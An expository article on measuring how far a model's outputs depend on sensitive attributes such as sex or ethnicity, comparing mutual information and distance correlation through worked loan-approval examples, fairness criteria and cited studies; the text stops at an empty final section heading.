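# Distance correlation and mutual information as measures of dependence between model outputs and sensitive attributes

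## What it means for a model's outputs to be independent of a sensitive attribute

Mutual information and distance correlation measure how strongly one quantity depends on another. In research on algorithmic fairness, the two quantities are a machine-learning model's outputs and a characteristic of the people it assesses, such as sex, ethnicity or age. Mutual information measures how much knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the characteristic. Distance correlation measures whether people who are far apart in output also tend to be far apart in the characteristic. Either measure is zero only when the output and the characteristic are statistically independent. Independence is one of the most widely used formal definitions of fair treatment between groups.

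A sensitive attribute (S) is a characteristic on which a model's outputs should not depend. Many papers call it a "protected attribute" because the list of such attributes often comes from anti-discrimination law. For example, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars creditors from discriminating by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, as the textbook chapter *Classification* notes.

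The output (Ŷ) is whatever the model produces for a person, such as a yes-or-no decision, a score, a vector of probabilities or a text. Many systems compute a score and then turn it into a decision with a cut-off. If the score is independent of S, the decisions are too at any cut-off, provided everyone faces the same one. But decisions that are independent of S at one cut-off don't imply that the score is. For example, a lender can approve equal shares of two groups at today's cut-off and unequal shares at a different one.

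### Recovering an attribute the model never receives

Withholding S from the model usually does not make its outputs independent of S, because other features can predict S. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings and dismiss "fairness through unawareness" as ineffective because data usually contain them.

These encodings often consist of many weak signals. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. Nobody could tell a person's sex from that one fact, but a browsing history contains many such facts, and together they identify it far more reliably. A model that learns to predict income or repayment will use the same combination whenever it improves accuracy, so deleting the sex column may barely change the model.

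A single feature can also be enough to reveal a sensitive attribute. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as features that can stand in for a protected characteristic, and adds that one value of a feature can reveal group membership even when the feature as a whole carries little information about the group. The value "Wife" in a census column on family relationships is an example.

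Free text contains many such cues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 nameless résumés, varying only the applicant's languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, and asked language models to guess ethnicity and gender. The models' F1, a classification score that equals 1 when every guess is right, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The models inferred ethnicity mostly from languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 with all the cues present and 0.130 once the researchers had removed languages, the last remaining cue.

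Those figures are probably near the maximum, since the researchers picked the cues from common stereotypes. Other results are more mixed. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) found that gender was highly recoverable from anonymised German résumés written by language models, but that predictions of ethnicity were close to random guessing. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a language model inferred gender and age from chat histories after the researchers had removed every explicit self-disclosure. It scored 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the majority class.

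Being able to recover S from the input does not prove that the output depends on S, because a model may not use that information. In the résumé experiment, the outputs did depend on S. Tan and colleagues had 18 models compare or score the equally qualified applicants, and the results favoured the cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, state the condition in its general form. The output is independent of S if, for every set E of possible outputs,

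P(Ŷ ∈ E | S) = P(Ŷ ∈ E).

Independence means that the whole distribution of outputs is the same in every group. Fairness researchers call this demographic parity or statistical parity. When the output is a yes or a no, it means that every group receives favourable decisions at the same rate.

Take a lender with two groups of applicants. Group B makes up 30% of them, and the lender approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The rate gap (Δ), the difference between the two approval rates, is 20 percentage points. As shares of all applicants, the decisions look like this:

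| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 35% | 35% | 70% |
| Group B | 9% | 21% | 30% |
| Total | 44% | 56% | 100% |

If the decision and group were independent, every cell would equal the product of its row and column totals, so approved members of group B would make up 0.30 × 0.44 = 13.2% of applicants. They make up 9%. Knowing the decision therefore changes the probability that an applicant belongs to group B, from 30% to 37.5% (21/56) after a refusal, or to about 20.5% (9/44) after an approval.

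Demographic parity does not settle whether this lender is doing anything wrong. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to it. A lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the approval rates match, and this can happen without malice when the lender has little data on one group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in how often they repay. Their alternative, equalized odds, requires independence only among people with the same true outcome (Y). Applicants who would repay must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must applicants who would default.

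The loan figures are compatible with equalized odds. Suppose two-thirds of group A and one-third of group B would repay, and in both groups the lender approves 70% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not. Group A's approval rate is then 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 50%, and group B's is 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 30%. The lender satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, because the overall approval rates differ by 20 percentage points.

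If two groups repay at different rates, a lender's decisions cannot have both equal approval rates and equal error rates across the groups and still be useful. Let t be the approval rate among people who would repay, f the rate among people who would default, and p the share of a group that would repay. The group's approval rate is f + (t − f)p. If t and f are the same in both groups but p differs, the approval rates are equal only when t = f, and then the lender's decisions are unrelated to repayment. *Classification* proves the same for scores, provided the true outcome takes only two values.

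The choice between the two conditions depends largely on how far one trusts the recorded outcome, Y. Y may reflect past injustice, in which case equal error rates measured against it do little good. For measurement, though, the two conditions have the same form. Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018), in *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, write equalized odds as zero mutual information between output and attribute given the true outcome, and an analyst can also compute other measures of dependence within each outcome group.

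### Penalties and audits

During training, a developer can add a measure of dependence to the model's loss as a penalty. Lee and colleagues minimise L + λψ, where L is the prediction error, ψ is the dependence between the outputs and the sensitive attributes S, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. When λ = 0, training minimises only the prediction error. The developer needs S in the training data to compute ψ, but the finished model need not take S as an input. This matters in insurance, where EU law forbids using gender to set prices.

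An audit measures a finished model's outputs without changing the model. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes an auditor who has each person's sensitive attributes, true outcome and decision, but who may not know which other features the model uses.

### What averages and correlations leave out

A loan decision is either yes or no, so one approval rate per group fully describes how decisions are distributed in that group. Scores can take many values, so two groups can have the same average score but different distributions. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.2 and the other half scores 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, but you can tell which group a person is in from their score, because only people in group A score 0.5.

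The Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations, is zero here. If S is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, the covariance is the average of S × Ŷ minus the product of their averages, which is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. With two groups, the covariance is always proportional to the difference between the group averages of Ŷ, so other differences between the distributions do not affect it.

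For yes-or-no decisions, the difference between the groups' averages captures any dependence on group membership. In the loan example, the correlation between approval and membership of group B is about −0.18, and it would be zero if and only if demographic parity held. In the spread example, the correlation between score and group is zero, but approval rates can still differ once the lender sets a cut-off. If the lender approves scores above 0.6, half of group B and nobody in group A gets a loan. If it approves scores above 0.4, half of group B and everyone in group A gets one.

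Pearson correlation measures only linear trends. If an insurer charges the youngest and oldest drivers most, premiums depend on age, but the correlation between the two may be zero. Lee and colleagues criticize earlier fairness penalties that relied on Pearson correlation because reducing it to zero does not guarantee independence.

### Fairness gerrymandering

When people have several sensitive attributes, a better measure does not help unless the analyst also applies it to the right variable. Kearns and colleagues imagine a population that divides evenly by race and by gender, with the two independent of each other, and a classifier that gives the favourable label only to Black men and white women. The approval rates are:

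| | Black | White | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The decision is independent of sex and of ethnicity taken separately, but the two together determine it completely. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. An analyst who computed mutual information or distance correlation for one attribute at a time would get zero, but can detect the dependence by treating the combination as a single attribute with four values. Independence from the combination guarantees independence from each attribute within it, but the table shows that the reverse does not hold.

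The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common bias-reduction methods often meet their constraints for single attributes but still leave substantial violations for intersectional groups, such as women over 60.

Reducing a model's dependence on a coarsely defined attribute can also leave differences among finer groups. Lee and colleagues trained a model on records of criminal defendants, penalizing dependence between its predictions and a two-valued ethnicity attribute, Caucasian or not. The gap between those two categories shrank, but the differences between the sexes and among the finer ethnic groups remained.

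Ten yes-or-no attributes combine into 1,024 groups, many of which will be nearly empty in most datasets. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking a rich family of subgroups for violations is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning algorithms can often do it in practice.

### The Adult and COMPAS datasets

Much of the experimental evidence comes from a few datasets. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 uses of the Adult dataset and 30 of COMPAS.

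The Adult dataset contains records of 48,842 people from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, with 14 attributes each, and the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found in *Retiring Adult* that this threshold is at the 76th percentile of income overall, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. They also found that the size of fairness violations changes substantially with the threshold.

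The COMPAS data come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Journalists matched a commercial tool's risk scores, from 1 to 10, with two years of later criminal records for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score, which violates equalized odds. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had wrongly kept a disproportionate share of reoffenders in some of the files.

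### Three views of how to measure dependence

Researchers who accept independence as the goal disagree about how to measure departures from it. Some use mutual information. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) uses it to cover demographic parity, equalized odds and intersectional groups in one formula, for outputs with any number of classes. Lee and colleagues prefer distance covariance, the unscaled form of distance correlation, largely because it accepts attributes of any type, including continuous ones such as age. Others prefer a different measure of dependence or a simple difference in rates between groups. Sharma, who focuses on screening a model's input features, objects that overall measures such as mutual information can miss a small subset of people whose group is obvious.

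The dispute is partly about what one can infer from a mutual information of, for example, 0.02 about how any particular group fares. It is also about data, because an estimate may require far more people than an auditor has, especially when the output is a long vector or a text. A measure that works well as a training penalty may also be a poor one to report in an audit.

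## The case for mutual information

In the loan example, learning a decision changes the probability that the applicant belongs to group B. Mutual information combines those changes into one number. Claude Shannon introduced it in his work on communication in the 1940s, and fairness researchers have used it since at least 2012. Their case for it rests partly on what the number means for someone trying to guess a person's group, and partly on a few rules for splitting and bounding it.

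### From entropy to mutual information

The entropy of the sensitive attribute is

H(S) = −Σ P(s) log P(s),

where the sum runs over the groups s. It measures how uncertain you are about a person's group when you know only the group sizes. Entropy is zero if everyone belongs to one group and highest if all groups are equally large. Natural logarithms give a result in nats, and base-2 logarithms give one in bits. The lender's applicants split 70 to 30, so the entropy is 0.6109 nats. An even split would give 0.6931 nats, or 1 bit.

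Among approved applicants the split is 79.5 to 20.5, with an entropy of 0.5066 nats. Among refused applicants it is 62.5 to 37.5, with an entropy of 0.6616 nats. That is more than at the start, because a refusal brings the two probabilities closer together. The lender approves 44% of applicants, so the average uncertainty that remains once you know the decision is 0.44 × 0.5066 + 0.56 × 0.6616 = 0.5934 nats. This average is the conditional entropy, H(S | Ŷ). Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

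I(Ŷ; S) = H(S) − H(S | Ŷ) = 0.6109 − 0.5934 = 0.0175 nats,

or about 0.025 bits. The measure is symmetric, so H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ | S) gives the same result.

A second route to the same number starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

In words, it is the average of the log ratio between the two probabilities, for cases drawn from P. Mutual information is the divergence of the actual table of outputs and groups from the table that independence would produce:

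I(Ŷ; S) = Σ P(ŷ, s) log [P(ŷ, s) / (P(ŷ) P(s))].

For the lender, the four terms of the sum are:

| | Actual share | Share under independence | Ratio | Term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 35% | 30.8% | 1.136 | 0.04474 |
| Group A, refused | 35% | 39.2% | 0.893 | −0.03967 |
| Group B, approved | 9% | 13.2% | 0.682 | −0.03447 |
| Group B, refused | 21% | 16.8% | 1.250 | 0.04686 |

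They add up to 0.0175 nats.

The total is never negative, although single terms can be. Since log x is never more than x − 1, −D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(Q/P) ≤ Σ P(Q/P − 1) ≤ 0, with equality only if P and Q agree everywhere. Mutual information is therefore zero only when every cell matches the independence table, which is demographic parity. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021) give this in *INFOFAIR* as their reason for preferring mutual information to Pearson correlation.

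In the earlier example of two groups with the same average score, the correlation was zero even though the score determines the group. If the groups are the same size, the mutual information is therefore 0.693 nats, the full entropy of S.

### A weighted average over groups

For a categorical attribute, one can also collect the terms of the sum group by group:

I(Ŷ; S) = Σ P(s) D(P(Ŷ | s) ‖ P(Ŷ)).

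Each divergence compares one group's outputs with those of the whole population. Their average, weighted by the groups' shares of the population, is the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' output distributions. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves the identity for attributes with any number of values. In the loan example, the divergence from the overall approval rate of 44% is 0.0073 nats for group A, whose rate is 50%, and 0.0413 nats for group B, whose rate is 30%. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.0073 + 0.3 × 0.0413 = 0.0175 nats.

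*Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021), however, argues that these weights make mutual information unsuitable when the majority group is much larger than the minority. If group B made up 1% of the applicants instead of 30%, with the same approval rates, the mutual information would fall from 0.0175 to about 0.0008 nats, even though members of group B would be no better off.

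### What the output is worth to someone guessing the attribute

Suppose someone predicts a person's group by assigning a probability to each group, and is scored by the log loss, −log q, where q is the probability given to the person's actual group. Without the model's output, the lowest possible average loss is H(S), achieved by stating the group shares. With the output, it is H(S | Ŷ), achieved by stating the probabilities updated on that output. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it equals the largest possible improvement in average log loss from seeing the output. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014), which treats the attribute as a secret that published data might leak, states this as a lemma. It also proves that under any bounded loss, the improvement cannot exceed a function of the mutual information.

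Roh and colleagues build on the same fact. They train a second network to guess the attribute from the model's predictions, and they prove that if this network guesses as well as possible, the mutual information equals H(S) plus the average log-probability the network assigns to the true group. Training a model against such a network was already common, and their theorem interprets the practice in terms of mutual information.

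Log loss can detect dependence that accuracy misses. In the loan example, group A is more likely whichever decision is made, so someone who guesses the most likely group is right 70% of the time with or without knowing the decision. Log loss also accounts for how the decision changes the probabilities.

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, give a more principled reason to choose mutual information. They define the benefit of a clue as the amount it reduces a guesser's expected loss, without fixing a loss function. They require only that the benefit not rise when you replace the variable being guessed with a simplified version that keeps all its information about the clue. They prove that if the variable has three or more values, mutual information is the only measure of benefit that meets this condition, up to a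 constant factor.

An example shows why one might want the condition. Suppose group A makes up half the applicants and groups B and C a quarter each, and the lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of each of the others. Someone who uses the decision to guess an applicant's most likely group says "A" every time and is right half the time, which is no better than guessing without the decision. If B and C, which the lender treats identically, are merged into one group, the guesser can say "A" after an approval and "not A" after a refusal, and is right 60% of the time. Knowing the decision now improves accuracy by 10 percentage points, although the lender has changed nothing. Mutual information is 0.020 nats in both cases.

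The argument is weaker for an attribute with two values. In that case, Jiao and colleagues find that a family of measures meets the condition, including the share of correct guesses. Many fairness studies compare only two groups, so the theorem does not single out mutual information for them.

### Several attributes, and the true outcome

Conditional mutual information, I(Ŷ; S | Z), is the average of the mutual information among people who share the same value of a third variable Z. Formally, it equals H(S | Z) − H(S | Ŷ, Z). It appears in the chain rule, which splits the information about two attributes into parts:

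I(Ŷ; S₁, S₂) = I(Ŷ; S₁) + I(Ŷ; S₂ | S₁).

The gerrymandered classifier favoured only Black men and white women. Its decision carries no information about sex, so the first term is zero. Within each sex, race determines the decision, so the second term is 0.693 nats. An analyst who treats race and sex as one attribute therefore gets 0.693 nats, the most a yes-or-no decision can carry.

Neither term can be negative, so independence from the combination guarantees independence from each attribute within it. Kang and colleagues point out that a developer who later cares about only some of the attributes therefore does not need to retrain the model.

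The third variable can also be the true outcome, Y. The condition I(Ŷ; S | Y) = 0 is then equalized odds, which the loan example satisfies. Swapping Y and Ŷ gives I(Y; S | Ŷ) = 0, which Hertweck and Räz (2021) call sufficiency in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*. Sufficiency requires that people who get the same output have the same chance of the true outcome, whatever their group. The maker of COMPAS relied on a version of it when answering ProPublica, arguing that the scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants.

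The lender violates sufficiency. Of the approved applicants, 93% in group A would repay, compared with 78% in group B. The chain rule shows how this violation relates to the others. Splitting I(Ŷ, Y; S) in its two possible orders gives

I(Ŷ; S) + I(Y; S | Ŷ) = I(Y; S) + I(Ŷ; S | Y).

The first term on the right, I(Y; S), is about 0.048 nats here. It depends only on how repayment differs between the groups, so the lender cannot change it. Because the lender satisfies equalized odds, the last term is zero, and the departures from demographic parity (0.0175 nats) and from sufficiency (about 0.030 nats) must add up to 0.048. A lender that keeps equalized odds can therefore reduce one departure only by increasing the other. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) derives this trade-off as a theorem.

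Differences in approval rates and error rates do not add up in this way. Earlier proofs showed that some fairness conditions cannot hold together, and the identity gives the amount by which at least one of them must fail. Hertweck and Räz used similar decompositions to predict which conditions a developer could improve together during training.

### Relabelling and later processing

Mutual information depends on the probabilities of the outputs, not their numerical values. A lender can report scores from 0 to 1 or from 300 to 850, or replace them with arbitrary codes, without changing the mutual information, as long as different scores get different labels. The measure therefore also works for outputs with no natural order, such as job categories. However, it does not reflect how far apart scores are. If everyone in one group scores 0.50 and everyone in the other scores 0.51, the mutual information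 is the same as if the two scores were 0.1 and 0.9.

If two scores get the same label, information can only disappear. Suppose that a later step turns the output Ŷ into Z, as when a lender applies a cut-off to a score, and that this step uses nothing else related to S. Then Z adds nothing about S to what Ŷ already revealed, so I(Z; S | Ŷ) = 0. The chain rule gives

I(Ŷ; S) + I(Z; S | Ŷ) = I(Z; S) + I(Ŷ; S | Z).

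The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(Z; S) ≤ I(Ŷ; S), which is the data-processing inequality. In the example with equal average scores, the score carries 0.693 nats of information about the group, but the decisions carry 0.216 nats, whether the cut-off is 0.6 or 0.4.

The inequality is most useful to developers who don't know what others will do with their model's representation. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) uses it to prove that if a representation is independent of the sensitive attributes, every prediction made from that representation alone satisfies demographic parity. This result doesn't cover decisions that also use other information. For example, a loan officer who sees the score and also meets the applicant has a second source of information about S, so the inequality places no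 limit on the officer's decisions.

When some dependence remains, the guarantee covers only information. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) criticises earlier work for treating the inequality as a limit on differences in approval rates. The inequality alone implies nothing about those differences, and limiting them requires a separate theorem.

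### From the prejudice index to MIFair

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, defined a "prejudice index" as the mutual information between the predicted class and the sensitive attribute. They intended it to measure indirect prejudice, their term for the dependence that remains after a developer deletes the attribute. They cited earlier results on the Adult data, where the share of people with high incomes was 19 percentage points higher among men than among women. The gap grew to 34 points in a simple classifier's predictions and was still 28 points without the gender column. They distinguished indirect prejudice from latent prejudice, the dependence between the attribute and the model's input features, which they also measured with mutual information.

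Ghassami and colleagues extended the approach to equalized odds in 2018. For an input X, sensitive attribute S and true outcome Y, their method looks for a representation U of X that is as informative as possible about Y, while keeping I(U; S | Y) and I(X; U) each below its own threshold. The limit on I(X; U) keeps the model from memorising its training data. Accuracy, fairness and compression are all measured in the same unit, and S and Y can each take more than two values.

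Researchers still use this formulation. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) looks for representations that satisfy I(S; U) ≤ ε, along with a limit on I(X; U). In *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint*, Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025) treat the case where the system has access to neither the attribute nor the task variable, and they allow a small dependence on the attribute. When that dependence is small enough, they can approximate mutual information with a quadratic expression and, under certain constraints, solve the problem in closed form.

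Mutual information is appealing partly because it is convenient. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, write that they chose it mainly because it is tractable and let them connect privacy with fairness. They also justify the choice by the guesser's log loss, and concede that the measure has "some caveats".

The broadest version is MIFair, the framework that Monnier and colleagues published in April 2026. They observe that each common definition of group fairness names something that should not depend on a person's group. They call it the benefit, B, and obtain it from the output and the true outcome. One formula then covers every definition:

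I(S; B) = Σ P(s, b) log [P(s, b) / (P(s) P(b))].

Monnier and colleagues work out five cases. In the loan example, where Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, they give these values:

| Fairness notion | Metric | Loan example (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | I(S; Ŷ) | 0.0175 |
| Equal opportunity | I(S; Ŷ) among people with Y = 1 | 0 |
| Predictive equality | I(S; Ŷ) among people with Y = 0 | 0 |
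| Equalized odds | weighted sum of the metrics for equal opportunity and predictive equality | 0 |
| Overall accuracy equality | I(S; B), where B records whether Ŷ = Y | 0.0029 |

The developer chooses the weights for equalized odds. If each weight equals the share of people with the corresponding true outcome, the sum is I(Ŷ; S | Y), the quantity that Ghassami and colleagues use. The lender's decisions do not exactly satisfy overall accuracy equality because they are correct for 77% of group A and 83% of group B.

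Although the same formula is used for different fairness notions, Monnier and colleagues warn in a footnote that the raw values are not, in general, directly comparable. They nevertheless compare the values for an ordinary model trained on the Adult data, which scored 0.0037 for demographic parity and 0.0019 for overall accuracy equality, and conclude that it was less biased in accuracy. Differences in rates between pairs of groups supported that conclusion, but given their footnote, the two raw values could not have established it.

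### Normalised versions

The largest possible mutual information depends on the number and sizes of the groups and on the number of possible outputs. Researchers divide mutual information by an entropy to get a value between 0 and 1, but they disagree about which entropy to use.

Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, divide I(Ŷ; S) by H(S). This gives the share of the uncertainty about the attribute that the output removes, and it reaches 1 when the output reveals the attribute completely. For equalized odds they divide I(Ŷ; S | Y) by H(S | Y), the uncertainty about the attribute left once the true outcome is known. For sufficiency they divide by H(S | Ŷ). Monnier and colleagues suggest dividing by H(B), which is H(Ŷ) for demographic parity. That ratio reaches 1 when the attribute determines the output. Kamishima and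 colleagues divide by √(H(Ŷ) H(S)), which gives the geometric mean of I(Ŷ; S)/H(S) and I(Ŷ; S)/H(Ŷ).

In the loan example the choice hardly matters, but for the gerrymandered classifier it matters a great deal:

| Divisor | Loan example | Gerrymandered classifier |
|---|---|---|
| H(S) | 0.029 | 0.50 |
| H(Ŷ) | 0.025 | 1.00 |
| √(H(Ŷ) H(S)) | 0.027 | 0.71 |

Race and sex completely determine the gerrymandered decision, so dividing the mutual information by H(Ŷ) gives 1. Dividing by H(S) gives only 0.5, because a yes-or-no decision is not enough to identify which of four equally large groups a person belongs to. An auditor would probably divide by H(Ŷ) to check for unequal treatment and by H(S) to check for disclosure of the sensitive attribute.

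Dividing by H(S) also reduces the effect of group size but doesn't remove it. When group B shrinks from 30% to 1% of applicants, the ratio falls by about half, to 0.015, while the raw mutual information falls to about a twentieth of its value. Hertweck and Räz say only that lower is better for values strictly between 0 and 1, and regard the philosophical meaning of those values as an open question.

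## The case for distance correlation

Distance correlation is computed from how far apart scores are, which mutual information does not reflect. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced it as a way to test whether two quantities are independent, however many dimensions each has. Fairness researchers later adopted it, mostly as a training penalty.

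### A calculation for four people

Suppose four applicants have S = 0, 0, 1, 1 and scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The first step is to find the distance between the scores of every pair:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Person 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Person 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

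The second step is double centring. From each entry you subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and then you add the mean of the whole table, which is 0.25. For persons 1 and 4 this gives 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.25. The full result is:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −0.35 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Person 2 | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
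| Person 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Person 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.35 |

Persons 1 and 4 have extreme scores, so they are further from the others on average. Centring removes that effect, and a positive entry then means that two people are further apart than expected from their average distances. This step is necessary because the plain covariance between two sets of distances can be zero even when the quantities are dependent.

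The distances in S are 0 within a group and 1 between groups. Every row mean is 0.5, so centring turns 0 into −0.5 and 1 into 0.5.

The third step is to multiply the matching entries of the two centred tables and average all 16 products. The eight within-group entries for the scores add up to −1.2 and the eight between-group entries to 1.2. The products therefore add up to (−1.2)(−0.5) + (1.2)(0.5) = 1.2, and their average is 0.075. This is the squared distance covariance. In symbols, with A and B for the two centred tables,

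dCov²(Ŷ, S) = (1/n²) Σ AₖₗBₖₗ.

Distance correlation rescales it in the way that Pearson correlation rescales covariance:

dCor²(Ŷ, S) = dCov²(Ŷ, S) / √(dCov²(Ŷ, Ŷ) × dCov²(S, S)).

Multiplying each centred table by itself gives 0.0325 for the scores and 0.25 for S. So dCor² is 0.075/√(0.0325 × 0.25) = 0.83, and the distance correlation is its square root, 0.91. Some papers report the squared value and others the square root, so 0.83 and 0.91 may describe the same data. The sample value is biased upwards when there are few people, so this example with four people only illustrates the arithmetic.

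The score identifies the group perfectly here, yet the distance correlation is below 1. Székely and colleagues prove that the distance correlation of a sample equals 1 only if one variable is a copy of the other, apart from a shift, a rotation or reflection, and a change of scale. These scores vary within each group, so they are not such a copy of S. Mutual information divided by H(S) would be 1.

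### The population definition

The sample formula estimates a population quantity that Székely and colleagues define through characteristic functions. The characteristic function of Ŷ is f(t) = E[exp(itŶ)], where E is the average over the population and i is the square root of −1. It measures how closely the values of Ŷ line up with a wave of frequency t, and its values at all frequencies determine the distribution of Ŷ completely. Two quantities are independent if and only if their joint characteristic function equals the product of their separate ones at every pair of frequencies. Squared distance covariance adds up the departures from that rule:

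dCov²(Ŷ, S) = ∫∫ |f(t, s) − f(t) f(s)|² w(t, s) dt ds.

Here f(t, s) is the joint characteristic function of Ŷ and S, and f(t) and f(s) are their individual characteristic functions. When Ŷ and S are single numbers, the weight w(t, s) is proportional to 1/(t²s²). When they are vectors with p and q entries, respectively, it is proportional to 1/(|t|¹⁺ᵖ|s|¹⁺ᑫ).

The squared difference is never negative and the weight is always positive, so the integral is zero only if the difference is zero at almost every pair of frequencies. Because characteristic functions are continuous, the difference must then be zero at every pair, which means the model output and the sensitive attribute are independent.

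Any positive weight would guarantee this for the covariance, but the choice of weight matters for the correlation. Székely and colleagues show that if the weight has a finite total, the squared ratio approaches the squared Pearson correlation as both variables are measured in larger and larger units. Suppose premiums are highest for the youngest and oldest drivers, so that their Pearson correlation with age is zero. The ratio could then be near zero merely because someone recorded premiums in millions and ages in centuries. The weight 1/(t²s²) grows so quickly near zero that its total is infinite, and with this weight the ratio doesn't depend on the units.

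The same weight is what turns waves into distances, because the integral of (1 − cos(tx))/t² over all t is proportional to |x|. If the variances are finite, the definition becomes

dCov²(Ŷ, S) = E[|Ŷ − Ŷ′| |S − S′|] + E|Ŷ − Ŷ′| E|S − S′| − 2E[|Ŷ − Ŷ′| |S − S″|],

where one and two primes mark a second and a third person drawn at random. For the four applicants, the three averages give 0.2 + 0.125 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.075, as before.

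The theory requires Ŷ and S to have finite means. Bounded variables such as decisions, probabilities and coded categories always do, but an unbounded output such as a predicted insurance loss may not. Without finite means, distance correlation can still be computed from any sample, but it is not guaranteed to converge as the sample grows. Székely and colleagues suggest either raising every distance to a power below 1 or transforming the variables into bounded ones in a way that preserves independence and dependence.

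*Brownian distance covariance* (Székely and Rizzo, 2009) derives the same quantity from random functions. One random continuous function (a path of Brownian motion) is applied to Ŷ and another to S, and the ordinary covariance of the results is squared. The average of this square over all such paths is the squared distance covariance. Ordinary covariance uses Ŷ and S untransformed, so it can be zero even when they have a curved relationship. Some of the random functions will still give a nonzero covariance, so the average is positive.

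*Fast Computing for Distance Covariance* (2014) illustrates the difference with nine patterns of data. In six of them, the variables are dependent, but the Pearson correlation soon falls to about zero as the sample grows, while the distance correlation stays clearly above zero. The earlier example, in which everyone in group A scores 0.5 and group B splits between 0.2 and 0.8, behaves the same way. With groups of equal size, its distance correlation is 0.67.

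If the two variables are jointly normal, any dependence between them is linear. Székely and colleagues prove that distance correlation then lies between about 0.89 and 1 times the absolute Pearson correlation.

### A yes-or-no decision and two groups

When decision and attribute each take only the values 0 and 1, distance correlation equals the absolute Pearson correlation. A distance of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so

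|Ŷ − Ŷ′| = (Ŷ − Ŷ′)² = Ŷ² + Ŷ′² − 2ŶŶ′.

Double centring removes the first two terms, because each depends on only one of the two people. It turns the third into −2(Ŷ − m)(Ŷ′ − m), where m is the overall approval rate. The distances in S become −2(S − π)(S′ − π), where π is the share of people with S = 1. The two people are drawn independently, so the average product is 4 Cov(Ŷ, S)². By the same argument, dCov²(Ŷ, Ŷ) = 4 Var(Ŷ)² and dCov²(S, S) = 4 Var(S)². Dividing gives

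dCor² = Cov(Ŷ, S)² / (Var(Ŷ) Var(S)),

which is the squared Pearson correlation.

In the loan example, the covariance is 0.09 − 0.44 × 0.30 = −0.042. The squared distance covariance is 4 × 0.042² = 0.0071, and the distance correlation is 0.185. An auditor who compares yes-or-no decisions across two groups therefore learns nothing more from distance correlation than from the Pearson correlation.

If the code squares the distances between scores, as many machine-learning routines do by default, distance correlation becomes the absolute Pearson correlation when each variable is a single number. A value of zero then no longer implies independence.

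### Scores, cut-offs and energy distance

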